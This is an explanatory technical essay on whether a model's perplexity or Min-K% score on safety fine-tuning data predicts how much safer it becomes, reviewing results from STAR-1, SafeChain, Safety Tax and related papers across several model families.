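# Does a model's prior likelihood of alignment data predict whether safety fine-tuning takes hold?

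## Safety fine-tuning and the scores used to measure familiarity

Safety fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on harmful requests paired with safe responses. Developers do it because a model trained to continue internet text or work through mathematics problems will often comply with harmful requests. The dataset can be small. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with five passes over 1,000 examples, and the share of test requests that got a harmful answer fell from 60.4% to 0.8%.

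The same safety data can affect models differently. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) fine-tuned two models on the STAR-1 safety dataset, and one gained 0.39 on a safety scale from 0 to 1 while the other gained 0.02. One proposed explanation is familiarity, meaning that the training takes hold where the starting model (the model just before safety fine-tuning) already gave the safe responses a high probability. Anyone with access to a model's probabilities can compute a familiarity score for a dataset without training anything. If that score predicted the result, a developer could choose data to suit the model, or reject a dataset, before training. Whether it does depends on how familiarity and success are measured, and papers on the subject differ on both.

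### What the training changes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole response y to a request x is the product of these probabilities along the response:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Supervised fine-tuning raises this product for responses chosen in advance. At each position in a chosen response, the model receives the request and the response up to that point, and produces probabilities for the next token. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the token that comes next in the chosen response more probable. In this method, called teacher forcing, the model always continues from the chosen text, even where it would have written something else by then. Training lowers the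 loss, which is the average of −ln p over the tokens of the response.

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls such data off-policy because the responses come from a source other than the model being trained. On-policy data are responses sampled from that model.

Because of the form of the loss, familiar text changes the model less, which is in tension with the familiarity idea. Training pushes up the model's output score for a token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. This factor is 0.1 for a token with probability 0.9 and 0.98 for a token with probability 0.02. A dataset to which the model already gave probability one would not change the model.

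Zhao and colleagues distinguish two effects of supervised fine-tuning. It can introduce behaviour that the model would almost never have produced, or it can shift probability among behaviours that the model already produced some of the time. A defender of the idea that familiarity helps can argue that a thousand examples are too few to introduce new behaviour but enough to make a model favour safe answers it could already produce. That seems plausible to a point, but a model that gives the safe responses a very high probability may already be safe and have nothing left to gain. If the argument is right, the largest gains should therefore come in the middle of the familiarity scale.

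### What a safety dataset contains

Two safety datasets can contain the same requests but differ greatly in familiarity because their responses take different forms. The simplest form is a fixed refusal, a stock apology that hardly varies between requests. Huang and colleagues built DirectRefusal, a dataset of this kind, by taking refusals from an existing collection and adding the same short thinking passage before each. An explained refusal gives the reason the request is harmful and often suggests an alternative. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, generated explained refusals by prompting an instruction-tuned model to analyse how and why each request was harmful.

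Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, so their safety data usually contain a reasoning trace as well as an answer. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a paper on traces that a model writes for itself, reports that the traces in the SafeChain dataset come from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes another such dataset, STAR-1, as compact, diverse and filtered. The SafePath method instead trains the model only on a short cue at the start of the reasoning ("Let's think about safety first"), so a familiarity score over the full response would depend almost entirely on tokens that SafePath does not train on.

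A small measurement by Zhang and colleagues gives an idea of how much the form of the response matters. They took a Llama-3-8B model and four harmful requests, and computed the loss before any training for four kinds of response:

| Response | Loss before training | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary fixed string | 7.09 | 54.37 |
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.56 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.22 |
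| Natural response written for each request | 1.23 | 7.34 |

For this model, a stock refusal was nearly as improbable as an arbitrary string of text. The gradient, or the overall push training would give the model's output layer, was eight times as large for the stock refusal as for the natural responses, roughly as the 1 − p rule predicts. The comparison used only four requests, and Zhang and colleagues leave open how much length, relevance to the request and familiarity each contribute. The natural responses probably also came from the instruction-tuned version of the same model, since the paper builds its training data that way, and the similarity between the two models would lower the responses' loss further.

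### Surprisal, perplexity and Min-K%

The surprisal of a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, in units called nats:

sᵢ = −ln p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

A token that the model gives probability 1 has a surprisal of 0, a token at one half has 0.69, and a token at 0.02 has 3.91. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal:

perplexity = exp((s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n)

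A perplexity of 4 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The average in the exponent is the training loss, so the perplexity of the safety responses under the starting model is the exponential of the loss at step zero. Computing it takes only one run of the model over each request joined to its response, reading off the probabilities at the response's positions. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes the procedure step by step.

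The Min-K% score looks only at the worst part of a text. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, devised it for membership inference, the task of deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data (how well it does that job is a separate question). Their reasoning was that an unseen text is likely to contain a few words which the model gives a very low probability, while a text from the training data is less likely to contain them. So they discarded the easy tokens and averaged over the K% least probable. As a surprisal, the score is:

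Min-K% = (sum of sᵢ over the K% of tokens with the highest surprisal) / (number of those tokens)

Suppose a response has five tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02. Their surprisals are 0.11, 0.22, 0.69, 2.30 and 3.91, which average 1.45, so the perplexity is about 4.3. The Min-60% score averages the surprisals of the three least probable tokens, which gives 2.30. The Min-20% score uses only the least probable token, so it is 3.91. At K = 100, the score is the average over all five tokens, 1.45.

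Two of the five tokens account for 86% of the total surprisal. This is fairly typical, since a few hard tokens determine such scores. Min-K% makes that explicit, and K sets how far the score departs from perplexity. Shi and colleagues tried values from 10 to 50 on a validation set and chose 20. Jia and colleagues used 60 on safety data, which is outside that range and makes their score much closer to ordinary perplexity than the original.

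The sign of Min-K% is not consistent across papers. Shi and colleagues define the score in their main text using log-probabilities, without a minus sign. The five-token example would then score −2.30 for K = 60, and a higher score, nearer to zero, means that the model has probably seen the text. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, follow this convention and note that perplexity runs in the opposite direction, with a low value pointing to a seen text. But the pseudocode in the appendix of Shi and colleagues adds up negative log-probabilities, so a high total indicates an unseen text. It also omits the division by the number of tokens, so longer texts would score higher for their length alone. Jia and colleagues also use negative log-probabilities, with lower values for more familiar text.

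Either convention works if used consistently. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) mixes the two. Its formula averages log-probabilities, but its decision rule classes a text with a high score as unseen. Read literally, that rule would label familiar texts as unseen and vice versa. From here on, Min-K% refers to the surprisal form, in which a lower score means a more familiar text, as with perplexity.

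### When two models cut the text differently

Perplexity and Min-K% both average over tokens, but each model family has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. One tokenizer may keep a long word whole while another splits it into three pieces, and the last two pieces are often easy to predict from the first. A model that splits text into more tokens can therefore have a low average surprisal without giving the text a high probability.

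Suppose two models score the same safe response, which is 300 bytes long:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 60 | 75 |
| Average surprisal (nats) | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Perplexity | 2.72 | 2.34 |
| Total surprisal (nats) | 60.00 | 63.75 |
| Bits per byte | 0.289 | 0.307 |

By total probability, the response is more familiar to A, which gives it about 42.5 times the probability that B does (the totals differ by 3.75 nats, and e^3.75 ≈ 42.5). Ranking the models by perplexity would wrongly put B first.

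The usual remedy is to divide the total surprisal by something that belongs to the text and not to the tokenizer. Bits per byte does this, as in the formula that *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses to compare models across tokenizations:

bits per byte = (number of tokens / number of bytes) × (average surprisal / ln 2)

Dividing by ln 2 only converts nats to bits. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark for how well models fit text from many sources, warns that per-token perplexity is not comparable between models with different vocabularies. It adopts bits per byte as the best compromise when models cannot share a vocabulary, as is normal for finished models from different developers.

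Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, tested the claim that bits per byte is neutral between tokenizers, using untrained models that spread their probability evenly over the vocabulary. On the same English text, two released tokenizers with vocabularies of 200,000 tokens differed by 0.88 bits per byte. Tokenizers are themselves built from data and turn common strings into single tokens, which lowers the bits per byte of common text before the model is trained. Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that no metric can have all three of these desirable properties: only the true distribution scores best, equal predictions get equal scores, and untrained models tie. Bits per byte lacks the third, which is probably the right one to give up when measuring familiarity, because the hypothesis concerns the probability that a model, tokenizer included, assigns to a text.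 However, a gap in bits per byte between two model families need not come from what either learned in training.

In the same paper, Schaeffer and Koyejo also split the surprisal of a correct multiple-choice answer into the surprisal of answering with one of the options at all, of choosing the right one, and of using the exact wording. Across 49 released models, changing the tokenizer mostly affected the surprisal of answering in the expected format, which accuracy ignores. Something similar must hold for safe responses, though the split is hard to compute for them. A model may refuse nearly every harmful request in one wording and still assign high surprisal to a dataset of refusals worded differently. A familiarity score on such data mixes the probability of refusing with the probability of using that particular wording, and only the first has much to do with safety.

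Converting to bits per byte also does not easily make Min-K% comparable across tokenizers, because the score uses only the K% of tokens with the lowest probability, and the tokenizer affects which tokens those are. One model may split a rare word into an improbable token followed by three near-certain ones, while another encodes the whole word as a single very improbable token.

Formatting and tokenization are two further sources of error. Chat models are trained with a chat template, which puts special markers around each turn of a conversation and, for reasoning models, usually adds one that opens the chain of thought. If the experimenter leaves the template out or uses another model's, the opening tokens of the response become improbable whatever their content. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* describes a subtler form of the problem, in which tokenizing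 the request and the response separately can produce a sequence unlike those in the model's training data, sometimes because of a single stray space.

The effect of such a fault depends on response length. If the wrong template adds 20 nats at the start of a 20-token refusal, the average surprisal rises by 1.0 and the perplexity grows by a factor of 2.7. In a reasoning trace of 1,000 tokens, the same 20 nats raise the average by 0.02, which is too little to notice. Even without such a fault, length affects Min-K%, which Shi and colleagues found separates seen from unseen text better on longer passages. A comparison between stock refusals and long traces is therefore partly a comparison of lengths, even within one model.

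### Gain, cost and retention

Safety fine-tuning can "work" in several senses. The safety gain is the change in a safety measure from just before the training to just after it. The reasoning loss is the drop in reasoning ability that the same training causes, which Huang and colleagues named the safety tax. Retention is how much of the safety gain remains after further training on other data. Familiarity might predict any one of these without predicting the others.

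Huang and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned three reasoning models, all derived from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, on DirectRefusal and on a sample of SafeChain. They measured reasoning with GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and safety by the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

| Model | GPQA before | GPQA after DirectRefusal | GPQA after SafeChain | Harmful before | Harmful after DirectRefusal | Harmful after SafeChain |
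|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.59 | 35.35 | 51.52 | 60.4 | 0.8 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek32B | 55.56 | 40.40 | 54.55 | 50.7 | 6.3 | 42.1 |
| LIMO32B | 49.49 | 34.85 | 41.41 | 29.5 | 1.2 | 30.5 |

SafeChain's traces come from a DeepSeek-R1 model, and DeepSeek32B also learned its reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, so it should be the most familiar with the data of the three models. After fine-tuning on SafeChain, it lost only 1.01 points on GPQA, while s1.1-32B lost 7.07 and LIMO32B lost 8.08. Huang and colleagues conjecture that data close to a model's own distribution do less damage. But DeepSeek32B's safety also improved by only 8.6 points, compared with 29.6 for s1.1-32B. If familiarity had an effect here, it protected the model's reasoning and did little for its safety. LIMO32B became slightly less safe on SafeChain, although it had room to improve, since DirectRefusal brought its harmfulness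 down to 1.2%.

If the stock refusals in DirectRefusal are as improbable for these models as they were for the one that Zhang and colleagues measured, then DirectRefusal was the least familiar data, yet it produced by far the largest safety gains and by far the largest loss of capability. Huang and colleagues did not compute a familiarity score, so this interpretation is untested. A test would be unusually clean, because models that share a base model also share nearly all of their tokenizer.

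Safety fine-tuning's effect on reasoning varies considerably with the data and the model. *STAR-1* (2025), which introduced the dataset of that name, reports losses of 1.1% to 3.0% on most of the models it covers and a gain of 1.3% on the largest. Safety gains also don't always last. Zhang and colleagues reduced Mistral-7B's share of harmful answers to 10.5% by fine-tuning it on natural safe responses, but the share was 70.1% after further fine-tuning.

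### One dataset with many models

The puzzle from STAR-1 concerns different models fine-tuned on the same data. Asking whether familiarity predicts the success of safety fine-tuning is likewise mainly asking which models a given safety dataset will help. In much work on predicting fine-tuning results, however, the model is fixed and the data vary.

In *TuneAhead*, for example, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, more than 1,300 times with different datasets and training settings, and tried to predict each run's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Predictions from a baseline that used only the model's perplexity on the training data correlated with the true scores at 0.92, with a typical error of 6.58 percentage points. The full method, which also uses other properties of the data and the first 100 steps of training, cut the error to 1.47 points.

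That is decent evidence for using perplexity to choose data for one model, but not for using it to choose a model for one dataset. With the model fixed, the tokenizer, chat template, pretraining and starting level of safety are constant, so a difference in perplexity can only come from the data. When the model changes, all of these change too, and any of them could produce both a low score and a good result. Luo and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each base model. On a Llama model, with fewer runs to train on, the correlation for the perplexity baseline dropped to 0.81. They also caution that a substantially different base model may need its own calibration runs.

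In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) made 50 variants of a one-billion-parameter model that differed in training objective, data mixture and filtering. They fine-tuned each variant on commonsense reasoning, question answering with retrieved documents, and question answering from memory. They then compared all 1,225 pairs of variants. The variant with lower perplexity before fine-tuning performed better afterwards in only 33% to 38% of pairs, depending on the task, which is clearly worse than chance.

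Part of the reason is probably the training objective. Some variants were trained on their last 100 billion tokens to fill gaps in text instead of continuing it, which would raise their ordinary perplexity without necessarily making them respond worse to fine-tuning. Ranking by perplexity over masked spans identified the better variant in 61% to 70% of pairs. Both perplexities were measured on the Pile, a general collection of text, and not on the fine-tuning data, so neither measures the kind of familiarity that matters for safety data. Still, the result rules out relying on general perplexity to predict which models will respond best to whatever fine-tuning data come next.

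## One safety dataset on three model families

For safety data, the familiarity explanation comes mainly from two of Jia and colleagues' results with STAR-1. One model, which had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, gained 0.39, while IBM's Granite gained 0.02. DeepSeek-R1 also generated the responses in STAR-1, so the first model had already trained on text from the same source. How much of the difference this explains depends on how much safer each model could have become and on how other datasets from that source performed.

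### A thousand examples from DeepSeek-R1

*STAR-1* started from 529,816 harmful instructions in 18 public collections and kept 40,961 after removing duplicates and near-duplicates. It set out a safety policy for each of eight categories of harm, with an objective and rules for when to refuse, when to give a limited answer and when to point the user to help. OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted the instructions into the categories. DeepSeek-R1 then received each instruction with the matching policy and wrote a reasoning trace and an answer. The prompt included instructions to cite the relevant parts of the policy and to treat the policy as the model's own memory, not as something the user had supplied.

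GPT-4o graded every result from 0 to 10 on safety, whether it applied only the relevant rules, and the soundness of its reasoning. Only 2,368 examples got full marks on all three. The researchers then removed examples from the most common categories and sources until 1,000 were left.

The finished examples contain the instruction, the trace and the answer, but not the policy, so a model trained on STAR-1 sees traces that cite rules missing from its input. Even DeepSeek-R1 would likely assign low probability to those citations without the policy. For models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the conversational style of the traces should therefore be familiar, but the references to numbered sections of a policy much less so.

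The researchers fine-tuned five "R1-distilled" models, which DeepSeek had made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on DeepSeek-R1's output. Training took five passes over the data, or 40 weight updates. They measured safety as the percentage of responses that the Llama-Guard classifier labeled safe, averaged over four sets of harmful requests. The last column below shows each gain divided by the model's headroom, which is the gap between its starting score and the best attainable score, taken as 100.

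| R1-distilled model | Before | After STAR-1 | Gain | Gain / headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 35.8 | 90.3 | 54.5 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 7B | 45.4 | 93.3 | 47.9 | 0.88 |
| Llama 8B | 55.7 | 94.6 | 38.9 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 14B | 64.5 | 95.6 | 31.1 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 32B | 68.4 | 96.1 | 27.7 | 0.88 |

The raw gain halves from the smallest model to the largest. *STAR-1* attributes this to larger models being safer to begin with. Dividing the gain by the headroom supports that explanation, because the resulting share hardly changes with model size. The share is also the same for Llama as for Qwen. Familiarity could still explain these similar shares, since all five models learned from DeepSeek-R1 and so may all have found the data familiar. But a 32-billion-parameter model almost certainly gives the same text a higher probability than a 1.5-billion-parameter one does, and their shares were almost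 the same.

The same paper contains a better test of whether data must suit the model. The researchers removed the reasoning traces from STAR-1 and trained on the answers alone. They trained ordinary instruction-tuned models, which answer without a trace, on both versions.

| Model | Before | STAR-1 with traces | STAR-1, answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 35.8 | 90.3 | 54.1 |
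| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 45.4 | 93.3 | 79.2 |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 55.7 | 94.6 | 89.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B Instruct | 81.6 | 94.1 | 94.9 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 80.7 | 93.8 | 97.5 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 85.0 | 91.4 | 97.7 |

Every reasoning model did better when trained with the traces, and every ordinary model did better without them. This fits the familiarity explanation, since each kind of model gained more from data in its usual format. But the result for the reasoning models could also have a more mundane explanation. If they still write a trace when tested, training on answers alone does not train the part of the response where they go wrong.

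The traces were in a format unfamiliar to the ordinary models, but training on them still closed about 68% of the distance to 100 for the two Qwen models and 43% for Llama. The unfamiliar format weakened the effect of training but didn't come close to eliminating it, so a gain as small as Granite's is harder to attribute to unfamiliarity alone.

### The comparison with Granite

Jia and colleagues fine-tuned three models on STAR-1. The first was the R1-distilled Qwen 7B model from the tables above, called "the DeepSeek model" from here on. The second was Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model that can answer with or without a reasoning trace. The third, Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview, has a different architecture from the other two. It combines the attention layers of an ordinary transformer, which relate each token to all earlier ones, with Mamba layers, which carry a compressed state forward through the text.

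The two safety tests, AttaQ and AIR-Bench, are scored from 0 to 1. AttaQ contains hostile questions in seven categories of harm, and a reward model (a model trained to rate responses as people would) scores the replies. AIR-Bench covers 314 kinds of risk taken from regulations and policies, and GPT-4o judges how often the model refuses. The table shows the scores of the DeepSeek model and of Qwen3 with its traces switched on.

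| Training | DeepSeek model, AttaQ | DeepSeek model, AIR-Bench | Qwen3-8B, AttaQ | Qwen3-8B, AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Reinforcement learning on STAR-1's prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

The text gives only one figure for Granite, an AttaQ gain of 0.02. It also reports that Granite was safer than the DeepSeek model before training and less safe afterward.

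To explain the contrast, Jia and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1's data suit models derived from DeepSeek-R1. They computed the Min-60% score of STAR-1 under the DeepSeek model and under Granite, and the scores were consistently lower, meaning more familiar, for the DeepSeek model. This, they write, "confirms" that the data are closer to DeepSeek-derived models and explains the larger gain. (They also read a low score as a sign of memorization, which is a separate claim.)

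The measurement confirms much less than that. Two models allow only one comparison, and a score unrelated to safety would order them correctly half the time. The models also differ in architecture, pretraining data, initial safety and post-training, any of which could affect the gain. Their different tokenizers make even the familiarity scores hard to compare.

Qwen3 gained 0.05 on AttaQ and 0.11 on AIR-Bench, but Jia and colleagues report no Min-K% score for it to compare with the DeepSeek model's. That score would have been easier to interpret than Granite's, because Qwen3 and the DeepSeek model both come from the Qwen family and have nearly the same tokenizer. If the two models' scores on STAR-1 were similar, familiarity with the dataset could not explain the difference between gains of 0.05 and 0.39.

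The training settings are another possible cause. Jia and colleagues used a batch size of 256, or about 20 updates over five passes, and half the learning rate in *STAR-1*. That was enough for the DeepSeek model, but it may have been too little training for Granite's hybrid architecture, on which nobody had tried the recipe. Training Granite with a higher learning rate would be an easy way to check.

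### How much room each model had

Granite gained the smallest share of its headroom, the gap between its starting score and a perfect 1. This counts against the simplest rival explanation, that Granite had less to gain. Its starting score appears only as a bar in a chart, but an upper limit can be inferred from the text. Granite gained 0.02 and finished below the DeepSeek model's 0.76, so it started below 0.74 and had more than 0.26 of headroom. It therefore gained less than 0.02 / 0.26 = 0.08 of its headroom, compared with 0.39 / 0.63 = 0.62 for the DeepSeek model and 0.05 / 0.27 = 0.19 for Qwen3.

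By that calculation, headroom explains little, because the shares differ by at least a factor of eight between the DeepSeek model and Granite. But the calculation assumes that a model can reach 1.0 on AttaQ. The score is a reward model's rating of the reply, not a percentage of safe replies, so a perfectly safe refusal may score well below 1. The best-trained models in the study reached 0.78 and 0.81. A ceiling of about 0.8 may be too low, since Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model that writes no trace, scored around 0.9 in the categories for which Jia and colleagues quote figures. Qwen3 also scored around 0.9 on questions about deception when its traces were switched off. The right ceiling for a model that writes traces is probably between 0.8 and 0.9.

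| Assumed best score | DeepSeek model | Qwen3-8B | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.62 | 0.19 | under 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.29 | under 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.71 | under 0.34 |

With a ceiling of 0.8, STAR-1 took both Qwen3 and the DeepSeek model most of the way to the best score that any method reached. Qwen3's small gain can then be explained without familiarity. Granite still trails, although the upper limit on its share rises to a third. If Granite started well below 0.74, its true shares are smaller than these limits and headroom explains less. The figures are also sensitive to rounding, because a gain printed as 0.02 could be between 0.015 and 0.025.

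Reinforcement learning gives another estimate of what was attainable. The model writes its own responses, a reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Jia and colleagues ran it on STAR-1's prompts without DeepSeek-R1's traces and answers. Unfamiliar text could not have held Granite back here, because Granite learned from text it wrote itself.

Granite still improved by only a little over 0.05. The baseline for this figure is unclear, because the paper reports it just after saying that the new model beats both the untrained Granite and the Granite fine-tuned on STAR-1. If the baseline is the untrained model, reinforcement learning gained about 0.05 in total, and STAR-1 captured roughly 40% of the attainable gain. If it is the fine-tuned model, the total gain was about 0.07 and STAR-1's share was 29%. The equivalent shares are 95% for the DeepSeek model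 and 63% for Qwen3.

The differences between the two methods are more informative than the ratios. Reinforcement learning beat supervised fine-tuning by 0.02 on the DeepSeek model, by 0.03 on Qwen3 and by 0.03 to 0.05 on Granite. If those differences measure the harm from training on text the model didn't write, unfamiliarity reduced Granite's gain by at most 0.03 more than it reduced the DeepSeek model's. In that case, most of the 0.37 gap between the two models' gains must have another cause, such as a safer starting point or a model that is hard to change by either method.

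Reinforcement learning may fall short for its own reasons, which weakens that argument. It ran for a fixed 500 episodes, depended on one reward model, and can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows sometimes. A supervised dataset well suited to Granite might have done better. No one has built such a dataset, so the reliability of the 0.03 estimate depends on how well reinforcement learning substitutes for it.

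### Two more datasets from the same family of writers

Training data from DeepSeek-R1's family is not enough on its own to improve the DeepSeek model. The other two datasets in the study also came from that family, but the model gained 0.19 on AttaQ from R2D-R1 and nothing from SafeChain.

*Reasoning-to-Defend* (2025) created R2D-R1 by having the 70-billion-parameter R1 model write traces for ordinary requests from Alpaca and harmful ones from AdvBench. It then trained Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Vicuna models on the traces. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) took 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak and had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B write five responses to each. It kept a prompt only if Llama-Guard judged all five responses safe, then picked one of the five at random for the SafeChain dataset, which has 40,000 examples.

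The model that wrote SafeChain's traces is thus a larger sibling of the DeepSeek model. Both learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, so the traces should suit the smaller model at least roughly as well as STAR-1's do. They may suit it better, since the larger model had no hidden policy to cite. Jia and colleagues give no familiarity score for SafeChain, but the score would have to be surprisingly bad for familiarity to explain the result. They attribute the result to lower quality and looser filtering, which implies that a familiar source is not sufficient.

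The mix of prompts may matter as much as the filtering. About 55% of SafeChain's prompts are harmless, and half of those imitate the style of an attack. Including these harmless prompts should limit needless refusals, but it also means that most of the dataset trains the model to comply.

SafeChain's failure is specific to the tests that Jia and colleagues used. *STAR-1* reports that fine-tuning the same model on SafeChain raised its average safety from 45.4 to 70.6. Jiang and colleagues measured increases in safety from 36.4% to 53.4% on one set of harmful requests and from 49.6% to 61.2% on another. Both papers judged safety with Llama-Guard and included test prompts from WildJailbreak, the source of SafeChain's prompts.

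STAR-1 drew its instructions from 18 collections, including AttaQ. The researchers removed training prompts that resembled their own test questions, but AttaQ was not among their tests, so the main comparison by Jia and colleagues may favour STAR-1. Overlap with AttaQ cannot explain the Granite result, because Granite trained on the same prompts. It also cannot explain all of STAR-1's advantage over SafeChain, since STAR-1 also did far better on AIR-Bench, which is not one of its sources.

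Training on SafeChain made Qwen3 less safe, lowering its AttaQ score from 0.73 to 0.49 and its AIR-Bench score from 0.40 to 0.29. This fits a weaker version of the familiarity idea, in which unfamiliar data disrupt what a model has already learned, while familiar data just don't help. But Qwen3 also started out safer, so its scores had further to fall, and after training it was still safer than the DeepSeek model.

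The losses in reasoning ability fit the weaker version somewhat better. On GPQA, the DeepSeek model lost 0.76 points after training on SafeChain and 2.71 after training on R2D-R1, while Qwen3 lost 2.52 and 7.70. As a proportion of the starting score, Qwen3's losses were more than twice as large. The pattern is weaker on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition math problems, where the DeepSeek model lost 8% of its score with SafeChain and 14% with R2D-R1, while Qwen3 lost 9% and 19%. STAR-1 does not follow the pattern, because Qwen3 improved slightly on both tests after training on it while the DeepSeek model lost 1.70 points on GPQA.

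Jiang and colleagues also ran a comparison that kept the same prompts and changed only the responses. They gave SafeChain's prompts to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that writes no reasoning trace, and fine-tuned two R1-distilled models on its safe answers.

| Model and data | Safe, StrongREJECT | Safe, WildJailbreak | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek model, no training | 36.4% | 49.6% | 39.3% |
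| with SafeChain | 53.4% | 61.2% | 39.6% |
| with GPT-3.5 answers | 95.2% | 96.8% | 14.5% |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B, no training | 46.6% | 48.8% | 40.4% |
| with SafeChain | 62.3% | 62.8% | 40.5% |
| with GPT-3.5 answers | 98.1% | 97.2% | 17.4% |

The answers from the unrelated model made both models far safer but cut their scores on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, by more than half. The sibling model's answers preserved coding ability but improved safety much less. Huang and colleagues had found the same trade-off with stock refusals. Familiarity again seems to track how much reasoning ability a model loses, not how much safer it becomes.

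However, besides having a different writer, the GPT-3.5 answers differ from SafeChain in leaving out the reasoning trace. Omitting the trace can by itself make these models safer. When Jiang and colleagues forced the DeepSeek model, before safety fine-tuning, to begin each response with an empty trace, its share of safe responses on StrongREJECT rose from 36.4% to 99.7%. Much of the benefit of the GPT-3.5 data may therefore come from teaching the model to skip its reasoning, which would also explain the poor coding performance.

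The empty-trace result also suggests another reason why STAR-1 worked so well on the DeepSeek model. The model could already refuse nearly every harmful request in that set, but its long reasoning interfered, so the thousand training examples only had to bring out an existing behaviour. It is unknown whether Granite had a similar unused ability to refuse.

### Prior alignment and capability

Granite may also have gained little because its developers had already made it safer. In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four base models and two instruction-tuned ones on two small safety datasets. The plain dataset mixed 240 refusals of harmful requests with ordinary conversations. The other had refusals of the same requests in the voice of a kind and honest fictional character, and the character's answers to personality questionnaires and everyday scenarios. Qwen3-Max,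 a large model from Alibaba, wrote all the refusals and character answers.

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, plain or disguised, that get an unsafe response. The table gives the average rate over five test sets, in percent. LRC-4B counts as a base model here, but it was distilled from an instruction-tuned model.

| Model | Before | After plain data | After character data | Share removed by plain data |
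|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.57 | 14.05 | 14.41 | 75% |
| Gemma2-2B | 73.55 | 7.68 | 1.76 | 90% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 65.84 | 15.31 | 8.69 | 77% |
| LRC-4B | 37.19 | 22.20 | 18.83 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 24.08 | 20.59 | 21.94 | 14% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 7.50 | 0.90 | 3.53 | 88% |

The most useful comparison is between Qwen2.5-3B and its instruction-tuned version, because they share an architecture, a tokenizer and their pretraining. Training on the plain data removed 75% of the base model's failures and 14% of the instruction-tuned model's. A difference in how many failures each model started with cannot explain this gap, because the percentages already adjust for it. The DeepSeek model and Granite could be a similar pair. Jiang and colleagues list the DeepSeek model as a descendant of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, while Granite was the safer of the two before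 STAR-1.

The instruction-tuned Qwen model already refused almost all plain harmful requests. Its remaining failures were nearly all on jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards. Its attack success rates on the two jailbreak sets were 54.72% and 61.45%, and fine-tuning on the plain data lowered them only to 50.65% and 51.28%. Dividing by headroom treats every failure as equally easy to remove, but these jailbreak failures were clearly harder. The same could be true of Granite's remaining failures.

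Pang and colleagues argue that training has to change an existing pattern of behaviour in an aligned model, whereas it can create a new one in a base model. As evidence, they cite gradients that were much larger for the instruction-tuned Qwen model than for its base version. Improbable text also produces large gradients, so the instruction-tuned model may have found the responses less familiar. They do not report familiarity scores, so either explanation is possible. Qwen3-4B-Instruct does not fit a simple rule, because it had also been aligned and the plain data still removed 88% of its failures.

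They also point to capability, because a weaker model may be unable to work out the principles behind the character's answers. Their example is Qwen2.5-3B, the only base model on which the character data did no better than the plain data. This explanation does not fit well with their other results. Gemma2-2B is smaller and averaged 63.73 on nine tests of general ability, against 68.88 for Qwen2.5-3B, yet the character data nearly eliminated its failures. Familiarity does not explain the Qwen2.5-3B result well either, since Qwen2.5-3B belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the data but benefited least of the base models from the character's answers.

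### Variation between training runs

Two models can also differ in safety by chance. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured this variation across 150 models with one billion parameters each. The models came from 25 recipes for pretraining data, with three pretraining runs per recipe that differed only in their random seed. Two copies of each base model then went through the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy. The researchers measured how often each model failed to refuse 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

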